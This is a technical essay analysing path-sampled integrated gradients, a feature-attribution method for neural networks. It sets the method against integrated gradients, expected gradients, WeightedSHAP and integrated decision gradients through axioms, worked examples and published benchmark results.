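Changing the density does not solve the problem. For every density, there is a quadratic function of this kind whose outputs differ at the two ends but whose average output at the sampled baselines equals its output at the input. Under uniform sampling, however, a one-feature counterexample must have an output that falls somewhere between baseline and input, because the attribution is positive if the output never falls and ends higher than it began.

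Even this may not hold for other densities. If all the baselines lie in the last tenth of the line, the feature in the saturating model gets zero attribution, although the model's output never falls.

In the PS-IG paper, Kamalov and colleagues list "sensitivity (dummy)" among the preserved axioms, meaning only the weaker requirement about unused features. Readers could miss this distinction in the introduction to the 2025 paper, where they read simply that PWIG retains sensitivity.

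PS-IG loses sensitivity(a) because it loses completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues derived sensitivity(a) from completeness by arguing that if only one feature has changed, it must receive the whole change in output. Lundstrom and colleagues add that this step also requires the unchanged features to get zero, which does not follow from completeness alone. In PS-IG the unchanged features get zero, but the changed one receives only the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output along the path.

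Lundstrom and colleagues therefore formulate sensitivity(a) differently for methods with a distribution of baselines. If the baselines differ from the input in only one feature, and their average output differs from F(x), that feature must get a nonzero attribution. PS-IG satisfies this version because the attribution equals that difference. But the new version does not cover 4t − 3t², where a user comparing the input with the original baseline would want to know that the feature mattered.

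### Can rescaling repair the sum?

For a linear model, the derivatives are constant and the formula reduces to

PS-IGᵢ = IGᵢ × (1 − E[s])

For every linear model, the attributions equal IG's values multiplied by the weight mass, which is 1/2 under uniform sampling. Dividing all attributions by the weight mass therefore restores IG's values for these models. The divisor does not depend on the model, so linearity and the other three axioms still hold after the division.

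Rescaling does not restore completeness. For x₁²x₂, the rescaled attributions are 1 and 0.5, which sum to 1.5, while the output changes by 1. Sensitivity(a) also still fails, because the zero attribution in its counterexample remains zero after rescaling.

Polynomials show why no constant factor works. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider a product of powers of the features' displacements from their baselines, such as x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ when both baseline values are zero. IG divides the product between the features in proportion to their exponents, so x₁ gets 100/101 and x₂ gets 1/101. The Shapley value would give each feature half.

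For a term whose exponents add up to k, PS-IG gives each feature its IG share times 1 − E[sᵏ]. Under uniform sampling, this factor is k/(k + 1), which is 1/2 for a linear term, 2/3 for a quadratic term and 3/4 for a cubic term. In 4t − 3t², the terms contribute 4 × 1/2 = 2 and −3 × 2/3 = −2, so the total attribution is zero. Dividing by the weight mass corrects the linear terms but makes higher-degree terms too large, by a factor that approaches 2 as k grows.

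Dividing by the weight mass also removes an apparent gain in stability. Lundstrom and colleagues derive a limit on how fast an IG attribution can change when the input moves. The limit is M + rL/2, where M is the largest possible size of the feature's derivative, L is the most the gradient can change per unit of distance, and r is the width of the feature's range. The same derivation gives a smaller limit for uniform PS-IG, M/2 + rL/3, but dividing by the weight mass of 1/2 raises it to M + 2rL/3, which is larger than IG's. For models with kinks, Lundstrom and colleagues show that IG can jump under an arbitrarily small change of the input. In their example, uniform PS-IG also jumps, but half as far.

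Another repair rescales the attributions for each model and input so that they add up to the full change in output. The scaling factor is the change in output divided by the sum of the PS-IG attributions. This restores completeness whenever the sum is nonzero, but it breaks linearity because different models need different factors.

Rescaling the attributions to sum to the output change breaks linearity, as the models x₁ and x₂² show. Each model's output changes by 1, so its one active feature gets a rescaled attribution of 1. For their sum, x₁ + x₂², the raw attributions are 1/2 and 2/3, and the output changes by 2. The rescaled attributions are therefore 6/7 and 8/7, instead of the 1 and 1 that linearity requires.

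The factor also becomes very large when the sum is close to zero. Take 4x₁ − cx₂² between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and vary c slightly:

| c | Raw PS-IG | Factor | Rescaled PS-IG | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 2 and −1.93 | 16.5 | 33 and −31.9 | 4 and −2.9 |
| 3 | 2 and −2 | undefined | undefined | 4 and −3 |
| 3.1 | 2 and −2.07 | −13.5 | −27 and 27.9 | 4 and −3.1 |

The model hardly changes between the rows, but the rescaled attributions switch sign. The same factor would multiply any estimation error or gradient noise.

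One could instead split the residual equally among the features and add it back. This keeps linearity and restores completeness, but it gives credit to features that the model ignores. If x₁²x₂ had a third, unused input, each of the three would get an extra 1/12.

| Method | Linear | Unused feature gets zero | Complete | Matches IG on linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
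| Uniform PS-IG | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Divided by weight mass | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rescaled to output change | No | Yes | Where defined | Where defined |
| Residual split equally | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The density that follows the output always gives attributions that add up to half the change in output, provided the output never falls along the line. Doubling them therefore restores completeness, but the method is not linear with or without the doubling.

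### Why a complete repair leads back to IG

Each repair gives up at least one axiom because, for certain sets of axioms, IG has been proved to be the only method that satisfies them all. The original argument for this had two gaps.

Path methods integrate gradients along a curve from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only these methods satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness, and that integrated gradients is the only path method that also preserves symmetry.

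The first claim relied on a theorem by Eric Friedman about dividing the cost of a project among its participants. Lundstrom and colleagues found that the theorem does not transfer to neural networks. In Friedman's setting, more demand never lowers the total cost, and nobody pays a negative share. But a network's output can fall as a feature increases, so negative attributions must be possible.

Friedman's theorem permits only monotone paths and averages over them, where a monotone path is one on which no feature reverses direction. Lundstrom and colleagues give a counterexample with the model x₁x₂, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). Their path goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). Only x₁ changes on the middle segment, where it gets an attribution of 1, and only x₂ changes on the last, where it gets −1. This method satisfies all four axioms, but no monotone path or average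 of such paths could give a negative attribution here, because neither derivative is ever negative.

Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity to exclude such detours. It requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as the features move from baseline to input. For smooth models, the only methods that satisfy this axiom along with linearity, completeness and sensitivity(b) are those that average over monotone paths.

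The symmetry claim also failed. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn cite counterexamples by Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas, which are path methods that follow the straight line when two features have the same value as each other in both the baseline and the input, but may leave it otherwise. They fix this with affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when, for example, a feature is converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius and the model is adjusted to match. They then prove four characterizations of IG. The right-hand column shows how these apply to PS-IG.

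| Conditions that together leave only IG | Condition that PS-IG fails |
|---|---|
| Monotone path method, symmetry, affine scale invariance | Being a path method, since all of these are complete |
| Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality | Completeness |
| Linearity, completeness, sensitivity(b), symmetric monotonicity | Completeness |
| Products divided by exponents, continuity under polynomial approximation | Products divided by exponents |

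Proportionality requires each attribution to be proportional to the feature's value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one feature's derivative is nowhere larger than another's, its attribution per unit of displacement is not larger either, even when the two features belong to different models. PS-IG satisfies both because it multiplies every feature's derivatives by the same non-negative weight. In the last row, PS-IG preserves the ratio of the exponents but not the total.

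The third row, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove for smooth models, is the most useful for judging repairs to PS-IG. PS-IG has three of the four properties, so any modification that keeps those three and adds completeness must turn it into IG. Adding the attributions from sampling the far end of the path turns PS-IG into IG in this way.

Without completeness, the other three properties allow many attribution methods. Lundstrom and colleagues show that linearity and sensitivity(b) make a feature's attribution depend only on the model's derivative with respect to that feature. Symmetric monotonicity then requires the weights on these derivatives to be non-negative and the same for every feature. The method must therefore, up to a constant factor, average the gradients over some distribution of points between the baseline and the input and multiply by the displacement. These points need not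 lie on the straight line from baseline to input unless completeness also holds, which requires them to be spread evenly along it.

### Does the sum matter?

The game-theoretic version of completeness is called efficiency, and Dubey, Neyman and Weber's semivalues need not satisfy it. For a continuum of players, the weights of these semivalues integrate to 1, as do the weights of PS-IG once they are divided by the weight mass. With such weights, each player in an additive game receives exactly what that player adds. Similarly, the rescaled PS-IG gives the same attributions as IG for a linear model.

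Kwon and Zou (2022) argue in *WeightedSHAP* that efficiency is not essential for explaining models. Multiplying all attributions by the same positive constant violates efficiency but preserves the order of the features, and many users only need the order.

This covers a change of scale, but PS-IG also changes the relative weight of early and late gradients. For the model x₁ + 0.9x₂² on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), IG attributes 1 to x₁ and 0.9 to x₂, while uniform PS-IG attributes 0.5 and 0.6, which reverses their order. Whether the new order is better is an empirical question.

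Kwon and Zou tested orderings using semivalues. They measured how much the expected prediction changes when one feature's value becomes known, given that a certain number of others are already known. The Shapley value averages these changes with equal weight for each number of known features. WeightedSHAP chooses from a set of weightings the one that scores best on a measure the user supplies. For this measure, Kwon and Zou added features from most to least influential and summed the prediction error that remained at each step.

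In a simulation, they used a linear model with 100 features, each pair of which had a correlation of 0.6:

| Weighting | Total prediction error (lower is better) | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.65 | 6.16 |
| Only the contribution made after all other features are known | 1.49 | 9.23 |
| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 | 7.90 |

Late contributions gave a better ranking than equal weighting but were harder to estimate. This gives some support to weights that rise along a path, but only by analogy, because Kwon and Zou average changes in expected predictions instead of gradients.

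WeightedSHAP beat the Shapley value on this measure, but it could not have scored worse, because the Shapley value was among the candidate weightings. Its results on measures it did not optimize are more informative. On a fraud dataset, the 14 features it ranked highest reached an AUC of 0.995 (AUC measures how well a score separates two classes, and 1 is perfect). The Shapley ranking did not reach that AUC with any number of features.

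Kwon and Zou say that semivalues keep all the Shapley axioms except efficiency. This holds when the weighting is fixed. When the program picks whichever weighting performs best on a particular model, linearity can fail for the same reason it can with a model-dependent density.

The case for completeness is that it gives attributions a unit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn write that it "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". An attribution of 0.2 means that the feature accounts for a change of 0.2 in the model's output. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this important when people use that output as a number, as in a model that sets insurance premiums from credit data.

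Suppose such a model adds $200 to a premium for late payments and $100 for existing debt, compared with a baseline customer, and the premium is linear in both. Uniform PS-IG attributes $100 to late payments and $50 to debt, and doubling corrects both figures. But if the $200 depends on the square of the number of late payments, and the baseline number is zero, PS-IG attributes $133 to late payments and doubling gives $267, so the customer would not get the correct figure of $200 either way.

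The sign of an attribution can matter even to someone who only wants a ranking. Under uniform PS-IG, the feature in 6t − 5t² gets a negative attribution, so it would rank below a feature that the model ignores, although it raised the output by 1. Kwon and Zou rank by absolute value, which avoids this problem, but the feature in 4t − 3t² would still get an attribution of zero and tie with the ignored feature.

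In *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Sarpong and Commey treat choosing a method as choosing which axioms to keep. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, so rankings also depend on the method. They ask researchers to report the assumptions behind an attribution, including the reference and the path. Researchers who use PS-IG should also report the density and any rescaling. For example, under uniform sampling, the attributions for x₁²x₂ are 0.5 and 0.25 without rescaling, 1 and 0.5 after division by the weight mass, and 2/3 and 1/3 after rescaling to the output change.

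## Does it make the explanation less dependent on the chosen baseline?

PS-IG makes attributions slightly less dependent on the baseline for some models and more dependent for others. A feature that has the same value in the baseline and the input still gets zero attribution. Expected gradients (EG), which averages over baselines from real data, can give such a feature a nonzero attribution, but the user has to choose the data. Kamalov and colleagues did not vary the baseline in either of their experiments, although they present PS-IG as a solution to the "baseline selection problem". The figures for the small examples below are hand calculations.

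### Features that match the baseline

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* illustrates the problem using a model that predicts a patient's risk from blood sugar and other features. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but IG with an all-zero baseline gives it zero attribution, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. Black pixels get zero attribution with a black baseline for the same reason. Using the image classifier Inception V4, the article shows that any colour chosen as the baseline receives no attribution, even where it is part of the main object.

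PS-IG has the same defect. At position s, the sampled baseline gives feature i the value x′ᵢ + s(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). If x′ᵢ = xᵢ, the sampled value is xᵢ for every s, so each draw contributes zero to the feature's attribution. Changing the density doesn't help, because it only reweights the gradients, and the formula still multiplies their weighted sum by zero.

The sampled baselines also represent missing information poorly. If the original baseline is black, they are darker copies of the photograph being explained. The one at position 0.8 has 80% of the photograph's brightness, so a person could still easily recognize the dog. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* makes a similar objection to using the image farthest from the input as a baseline, because that image also contains a lot of information about the input.

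Kamalov and colleagues defend sampling on the line by citing work on SMOTE, a technique that creates synthetic training examples by interpolating between similar real ones. They take this to suggest that sampling on the line captures the local structure of the data. But the analogy is weak, because a line from a black image to a photograph does not connect two similar real examples.

### Moving the original baseline

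The original baseline determines the whole line, so moving it also moves every baseline that PS-IG can sample. For x₁²x₂ at the input (1, 1), three possible baselines have an output of zero:

| Original baseline | IG for x₁ and x₂ | Uniform PS-IG for x₁ and x₂ | Sum of PS-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.667 and 0.333 | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.75 |
| (1, 0) | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 0.667 and 0 | 0.667 |

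Both methods give all the credit to x₂ in the second row and to x₁ in the third.

PS-IG can depend less on the baseline than IG does when the baseline moves only a little. Shifting the baseline shifts the point at path position α by only 1 − α times as much. Late gradients therefore change less than early ones, and PS-IG gives them more weight. For the model x₁x₂, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 0.1) raises IG's attribution for x₁ by 10%, from 0.5 to 0.55, and PS-IG's by 5%, from 0.333 to 0.35. But x₂'s attribution falls by 10% under both methods, because its displacement shrinks by 10% and path weights do not affect that.

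For the saturating model 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, PS-IG is more sensitive to the baseline than IG. Moving the baseline from 0 to 0.1 lowers IG's attribution by 10% and PS-IG's by 15%.

A rising weight may also make the attributions more trustworthy. Sarpong and Commey point out that the early part of a line from an all-zero (black) baseline lies outside the data, where training does not constrain the gradients. PS-IG gives that part little weight, but this doesn't make black a more suitable baseline.

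### What the averaged reference output protects

The sum of the PS-IG attributions is robust to a disturbance close to the original baseline, as Kamalov and colleagues claim. The attributions of individual features are also somewhat robust. Under uniform sampling, each gradient in the first 1% of the line has a weight of at most 0.01, so a disturbance there has little effect on any feature's attribution unless the feature's gradients there are enormous.

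But the attributions can change even when their sum does not. Adding x₁ − x₂ to the model x₁²x₂ leaves the output unchanged everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the average reference output also stays the same. The PS-IG attributions to x₁ and x₂ change from 0.5 and 0.25 to 1 and −0.25.

Averaging also makes the sum of the attributions depend on the baseline in a way that IG's sum does not. In the table above, IG's attributions sum to 1 for all three baselines because the model's output is the same at each. The PS-IG sums range from 0.5 to 0.75 because the model's average output differs from one line to another.

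### Averaging over data

Erion and colleagues developed EG to avoid having to choose a single baseline. It draws baselines from a data distribution D, in practice usually the training set:

EGᵢ(x) = E[IGᵢ(x; x′)], with x′ drawn from D

The EG attributions add up to F(x) minus the average output over the data.

The model F = (1 − x₁)x₂ shows the difference from PS-IG. It detects a dark object with brightness x₁ against a light background with brightness x₂. The input is (0, 1), where the output is 1. Suppose the data consist of four equally common images, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). With these images as baselines, in that order, IG attributes 0, 0, 0.5 and 1 to the object, and 1, 0, 0.5 and 0 to the background.

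| Method | Object x₁ | Background x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform PS-IG, black baseline | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| IG, white baseline | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uniform PS-IG, white baseline | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| EG, four images | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

With a black baseline, PS-IG gives the dark object zero attribution, although the output would fall to zero if the object were white. EG gives the object and the background equal attribution, because half of the images have a light object. Averaging PS-IG over the four baselines also gives them equal attribution, 0.208 each. The object's attribution is then nonzero because the original baselines vary, and sampling along the lines does not contribute to this.

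In 2019, Erion and colleagues compared EG with IG, plain gradients and random scores on synthetic data with correlated features, using 900 samples for training and 100 for testing. They used 18 measures of whether a method finds the important features. For each measure, they kept or removed features according to their positive, negative or absolute attributions and replaced the missing ones in one of three ways. EG beat IG, the next best method, on 17 of the 18 measures, usually by about 2% and at most by 7%.

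The reported p-value, 7.2 × 10⁻⁵, is the probability of getting at least 17 heads in 18 tosses of a fair coin. But the measures overlap and use the same kind of synthetic data, so they are not independent, and the p-value overstates the evidence. The result still favoured EG over IG at the time, but it is not evidence for PS-IG, which does not use baselines from the data.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* tested several kinds of baseline on 1,000 correctly classified images. When the test removed the pixels with the highest attributions, baselines from the training data or uniform noise lowered the network's output faster than most others. When it removed a box around the centre of the attribution map, all the baselines performed about equally and only slightly better than a random map. A blurred baseline did well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, so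 the test may favour baselines that resemble the way it removes information.

EG can also shift credit too far in the other direction. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) describes IG as underestimating dark pixels and EG as overestimating the background in one example image. It proposes using references from the neighbourhood of the input.

### In what sense PS-IG is a special case

PS-IG is a special case of EG only if the baseline distribution can depend on the input, because PS-IG samples baselines along a different line for each input. Erion and colleagues' version of EG uses the same data distribution for every input.

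The difference matters when a user compares two explanations. In the saturating model, the inputs 1 and 2 both have an output of 1. EG gives them the same attribution because it subtracts the same average output from both. Uniform PS-IG from baseline 0 gives 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second, because more of the path to 2 lies on the plateau. PS-IG satisfies EG's formula for each input separately, but lacks the common reference that makes EG attributions comparable.

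### Which data should count?

With EG, the user chooses a distribution of baselines instead of a single baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, warn that this choice can change attributions "not just in quantity, but also in quality". In the dark-object model, suppose the object is dark in 90% of the images and the background is still light in half of them, independently of the object. EG then attributes 0.075 to the object and 0.475 to the background, compared with 0.375 to each before.

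How a method uses the data also matters. Some Shapley methods fix certain features at their input values and average over only the data points that share those values. Sundararajan and Najmi show that a feature the model doesn't use can then receive credit. In their example, the model is y², the input is x = y = 5, and hardly any other data point has either value. The two features get 11.25 each, although the model ignores x. EG would give x no credit, because the model's derivative with respect to x is zero everywhere.

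Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, argue that some baselines should get more weight than others. For each baseline, they rank the pixels by their IG attributions and count how many top-ranked pixels they must mask to halve the class score. They give more weight to baselines that require fewer masked pixels. They used six baselines: black, white, the image's median colour, the average colour of its corners, and two images of random noise.

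On seven networks, the weighting improved a deletion score by 27.31% on average compared with equal weights. That score measures how much of the network's confidence remains as the test removes the highest-ranked pixels. The overlap between the attributions and the labelled object improved by 11.89%. The weighted maps took about 3.45 seconds per image to compute instead of 0.60.

The weights already favour baselines that do well when pixels are masked, which makes the deletion result less impressive. The overlap score does not have this problem, but if a network relies on the background, greater overlap with the object would make the map less accurate. Tran and colleagues call the equally weighted version EG, but none of their six baselines comes from a dataset, so the experiment does not compare their method with Erion and colleagues' usual form of EG. If the same weights were applied to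 baselines on a PS-IG line, they would only change the sampling density, and matching features would still get zero attribution.

### Neutral predictions instead of neutral inputs

One can also define the reference by what the model predicts. *FRInGe* uses a prediction that gives every class the same probability. It starts at the input and changes the image in small steps to move the prediction towards this uniform one, then accumulates gradients along the path. A black pixel can change on the way, so it can receive credit. Across six networks trained on ImageNet, *FRInGe* reports its clearest gains on the Magnitude Aligned Scoring measure. It was competitive with existing methods on other measures, including tests that remove or restore pixels. The attributions explain the difference between the input and the final image on the path, whose prediction may not be exactly uniform.

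Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, prefers real observations as references. To explain why a prediction differs from the model's average prediction, he compares the input with observations whose predictions are close to that average. His algorithm selects a fixed number of them and adjusts the selection to bring their mean prediction as close as possible to the average. The selection involves no random draws, so repeating the analysis gives the same references. He illustrates the method with a synthetic regression and handwritten digits.

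Hentschel developed this for Shapley values, but his main argument carries over to IG. Suppose the dark-object model has three equally common observations, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 1), with outputs 0, 1 and 0.5. The average output is 0.5, so only the last observation is neutral. For the input (0, 1), averaging IG over all three gives the object 1/6 and the background 1/3. Using only the neutral observation gives the object 1/2 and the background 0. Both totals are 1/2, so the average output of the references does not determine how the total is divided between the features.

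PS-IG does not ensure that the reference output is neutral. For the earlier classifier whose output levels off after 30% of the line, the reference output is 0.85, so the attributions account only for the difference between a confident prediction and a fairly confident one.

Cui and Fan (2026) defend the all-zero baseline in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*. They argue that people and networks both understand images through pixel values, for which black is the natural zero, so the network's prediction for a black image should serve as the reference output. On this view, black pixels should get zero attribution. But which color counts as zero depends on how the image is stored. If the numbers recorded darkness instead of brightness, the all-zero image would be white. In the dark-object model, this change would move all of IG's attribution from the background to the object.

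### When the question fixes the baseline

Sarpong and Commey note that some dependence on the baseline is unavoidable, because without one there is no output change to explain. Sometimes the user's question determines the baseline. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, consider a bank that forecasts its credit losses twice and wants to know which input changes account for the difference. The first run is the baseline and the second is the input.

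They compare the formulas, requirements and computational demands of several attribution methods, but do not test the methods numerically. Their analysis shows that averaging over other references changes what is explained. EG explains the difference between the second forecast and the average forecast over the references, which equals the difference between the two runs only in special cases, such as when every reference is the first run. They also warn that gradient methods may not suit inputs that cannot change gradually, such as a new version of the bank's model.

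Suppose the forecast loss is the amount lent times the share lost. The amount lent is $100 million in the first run and $120 million in the second, and the share lost is 2% in the first and 3% in the second, so the forecast loss rises from $2 million to $3.6 million.

| Method | Amount lent | Share lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | $0.50 million | $1.10 million | $1.60 million |
| Uniform PS-IG | $0.27 million | $0.57 million | $0.83 million |

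PS-IG compares the second run with an average of mixtures of the two runs, which the bank did not ask about. Its attributions leave $0.77 million of the increase unexplained, and doubling them gives $1.67 million, which is more than the whole increase.

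## Which part of the path is informative in trained networks?

PS-IG gives late gradients at least as much weight as early ones. This helps only if the gradients near the input explain the output better than those near the baseline. Published evidence on image classifiers suggests the opposite, since most of the rise in a class's score happens early on the path and attributions from the later part do worse in tests. The evidence from language models is mixed, and nobody appears to have tested PS-IG on a trained network. The small examples and the estimates for PS-IG below are hand calculations.

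### What a rising weight does under saturation

In the saturating model F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, IG gives an attribution of 1 and uniform PS-IG gives 1/4. Sampling baselines only from the second half of the line gives 0, because the output has already reached 1 there. The gradient on this plateau is zero, so the only error is the lost signal from the first half. In a network with thousands of pixels, the gradients on a plateau may be large but cancel in the total, and a weight that rises along the path then also amplifies them. How much this matters depends on how long the plateaus are and how large the gradients on them remain.

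### Splitting the path in image classifiers

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured both quantities on 2,500 ImageNet images using three networks. They explained the logit of the labelled class, its raw score before the network converts scores into probabilities. The baseline was all zeros in normalized pixel values, which is a grey image, and they computed IG with 200 right-endpoint steps.

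For each image, Left IG integrates along the line up to the first position where the logit has completed 90% of its rise, and Right IG integrates along the rest. For every pixel, the two add up to IG. Over the whole image, the Left IG attributions sum to 90% of the change in output and the Right IG attributions to 10%.

Positive and negative attributions can cancel in a sum, so Miglani and colleagues also compared the maps by their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared attributions. The last column below, which is not theirs, compares the average weight that uniform PS-IG gives to the gradients after the cut with the average weight it gives to those before it.

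| Network | Average position of the cut | Norm of Right IG divided by norm of Left IG | Later weight divided by earlier weight, uniform PS-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.280 | 2.48 | 4.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.382 | 1.77 | 3.6 |
| VGG-19 | 0.489 | 1.73 | 3.0 |

The stretch of the path that accounts for a tenth of the rise produces the larger map in all three networks. Miglani and colleagues repeated the measurement with the cut at 99% of the rise. In Inception-v3, the stretch responsible for the last 1% still gave a map 1.57 times as large as the stretch responsible for the other 99%. The ratio was 1.05 for ResNet-50 and 0.76 for VGG-19.

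The paper attributes this to the length of the plateau. In its example image, the gradient peaks where the logit climbs and is smaller afterwards, but it stays well above zero for the remaining two thirds of the line. IG therefore resembles its late part more than its early part. In Inception-v3, the average cosine similarity between full IG and Right IG was 0.88, compared with 0.63 between full IG and Left IG. The similarity between Left IG and Right IG was only 0.26, so the two parts of the line give quite different explanations of the same prediction.

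Miglani and colleagues then tested which explanation was better. To measure faithfulness, they set pixels to zero in steps of 10%, once from the highest attribution down and once from the lowest up, and took the area between the two output curves. A large area means the ranking separates pixels that matter from those that don't. To measure sensitivity, they perturbed each image slightly in ten random ways and recorded the largest change in the map, divided by the map's size.

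| Measure | Network | Left IG | Full IG | Right IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | Inception-v3 | 0.284 | 0.249 | 0.157 |
| | ResNet-50 | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.088 |
| | VGG-19 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.081 |
| Sensitivity (lower is better) | Inception-v3 | 0.534 | 0.571 | 0.671 |
| | ResNet-50 | 0.771 | 0.807 | 0.915 |
| | VGG-19 | 0.597 | 0.712 | 0.896 |

Right IG is PS-IG with every baseline sampled at the cut. It did worst on both measures in all three networks. Compared with full IG, its faithfulness was 37–40% lower and its sensitivity 13–26% higher. The higher sensitivity counts against the argument that PS-IG stabilizes attributions by damping early gradients, since Right IG removes those gradients entirely and is less stable as a result.

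### How far this carries over to uniform PS-IG

Miglani and colleagues did not test uniform sampling, which keeps some of the early gradients. With the cut at 0.28, uniform sampling gives the early gradients an average weight of 0.14 and the later ones 0.64. If the logit rises evenly within each part, the PS-IG attributions sum to 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.19 of the change in output. About a third of this sum comes from the plateau, compared with a tenth in IG.

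Adding 0.14 times Left IG to 0.64 times Right IG gives an estimate of the uniform PS-IG map. With the average norms and similarities for Inception-v3, this estimate has a cosine similarity above 0.99 with Right IG. The method somewhat overestimates similarity, giving 0.94 between full IG and Right IG when the measured average is 0.88. It also ignores that uniform sampling weights points unevenly within each part of the path. Still, uniform PS-IG on this network would probably be hard to distinguish from Right IG.

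The experiment warrants caution because the networks are about a decade old and Miglani and colleagues used a single baseline. The cut also depends on the image and the model, while PS-IG normally uses one density for every input. The faithfulness test may favour Left IG because it replaces removed pixels with the same grey used as the baseline. *FRInGe* raises a similar suspicion about a blurring method that scores best in blur-based tests. However, the sensitivity test, which does not remove pixels, ranks the three methods in the same order.

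The result also depends on explaining the logit rather than the probability. Converting logits to probabilities multiplies the gradient of the class's own logit by P(1 − P), where P is the class's probability. This factor is 0.25 at P = 0.5 and about 0.01 at P = 0.99. When the plateau has a probability close to 1, its gradients therefore shrink and contaminate the map less. Miglani and colleagues add that this doesn't solve the problem in general, because a plateau at an intermediate probability keeps a much larger factor. The shrinkage also has a drawback for PS-IG, because the highest weights then fall on gradients that have almost vanished.

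### Weighting by the change in output

Cutting the line at 90% of the rise is crude, because it keeps any plateau that comes before the cut. Integrated decision gradients (IDG), from the 2023 paper *Integrated Decision Gradients*, replaces the cut with a continuous weight, the path derivative F′(α):

IDGᵢ = dᵢ × ∫₀¹ F′(α) hᵢ(α) dα

Here dᵢ is the feature's displacement and hᵢ(α) its derivative at position α, as before. The gradients are weighted by F′, which is zero where the output is flat and large where it climbs quickly. Gradients in flat regions therefore contribute nothing, however large they are. Because this weight can fall as well as rise along the path, no fixed scheme for sampling baselines on the line reproduces it in general.

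Much of the weight may be on a very short stretch, which evenly spaced steps can miss. The program first runs the network at 50 evenly spaced positions to see where the output rises. It then distributes 50 gradients over the intervals in proportion to the rise in each, and multiplies each gradient by the length of its step. In one example, 31 of the 50 gradients fell in the first fifth of the line, where the logit rose from 0 to 7.2. The resulting map looked as good as one from 600 evenly spaced steps.

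*Integrated Decision Gradients* compares its method with IG and Left IG on 5,000 ImageNet images, using a black baseline and 50 steps. The deletion test blacks out pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and the insertion test adds them to a blurred image in the same order. Both scores average the class probability as the pixels are removed or added.

| Network | Insertion (higher is better): IG, Left IG, IDG | Deletion (lower is better): IG, Left IG, IDG |
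|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.498, 0.535, 0.592 | 0.181, 0.148, 0.108 |
| ResNet152 | 0.517, 0.562, 0.615 | 0.202, 0.148, 0.118 |
| ResNeXt | 0.276, 0.299, 0.324 | 0.101, 0.078, 0.068 |

IDG also had the best scores on two more insertion tests, ahead of two methods that bend the path. Left IG beat IG in all twelve comparisons. This matters more for PS-IG than IDG's success does, because it confirms the advantage of the early part of the path with different networks, another baseline and other tests.

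Some of IDG's gain comes from the placement of the steps. In a separate comparison on ResNet101, adaptive steps alone improved IG's deletion score from 0.167 to 0.146. The new weight with even steps improved it to 0.135, and combining the new weight with adaptive steps improved it to 0.110. Adaptive steps alone therefore gave about two thirds of the improvement that the new weight gave alone, although *Integrated Decision Gradients* calls their effect on IG minor.

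### Does IDG keep completeness and linearity?

*Integrated Decision Gradients* claims that IDG satisfies the same axioms as IG if the output never falls along the line. It does not. Adding up the formula over all features gives

Σᵢ IDGᵢ = ∫₀¹ F′(α)² dα

which is usually different from the change in output. In the saturating model, F′ is 2 on the first half of the line, so IDG gives 2 × ∫ 2 dα from 0 to 1/2 = 2, while the output changes by 1. (*Integrated Decision Gradients* gives 2 as the IG attribution for this model, but IG's formula gives 1.)

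Linearity fails, as it does whenever the weight depends on the model. Doubling F doubles both the gradient and its weight, which quadruples the attributions. Reversing the sign of F leaves them unchanged. For example, if F = −x and x goes from 0 to 1, the feature gets an attribution of +1 even though it lowered the output by 1.

The proof in the paper's appendix that IDG is a path method on the same straight line relies on changing the variable of integration from path position to output. But a path method, as Lundstrom and colleagues use the term, multiplies each derivative by the rate at which the feature moves. Travelling the line at a different speed changes that rate and the time spent at each point by factors that cancel, so the attributions stay the same, and IDG would equal IG if the proof were right.

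Unlike PS-IG, IDG always gives a nonzero attribution when only one feature differs between baseline and input and the output changes, because the attribution is then the integral of a square. For the function 4t − 3t², uniform PS-IG gives 0 and IDG gives 4. This is a poor measure of a change of 1, but the feature at least appears in the ranking. IDG's failure to satisfy completeness does not undermine the insertion and deletion results, because those tests use only the order of the pixels. A more practical concern is that IDG reverses the sign of every gradient where the output decreases along the path.

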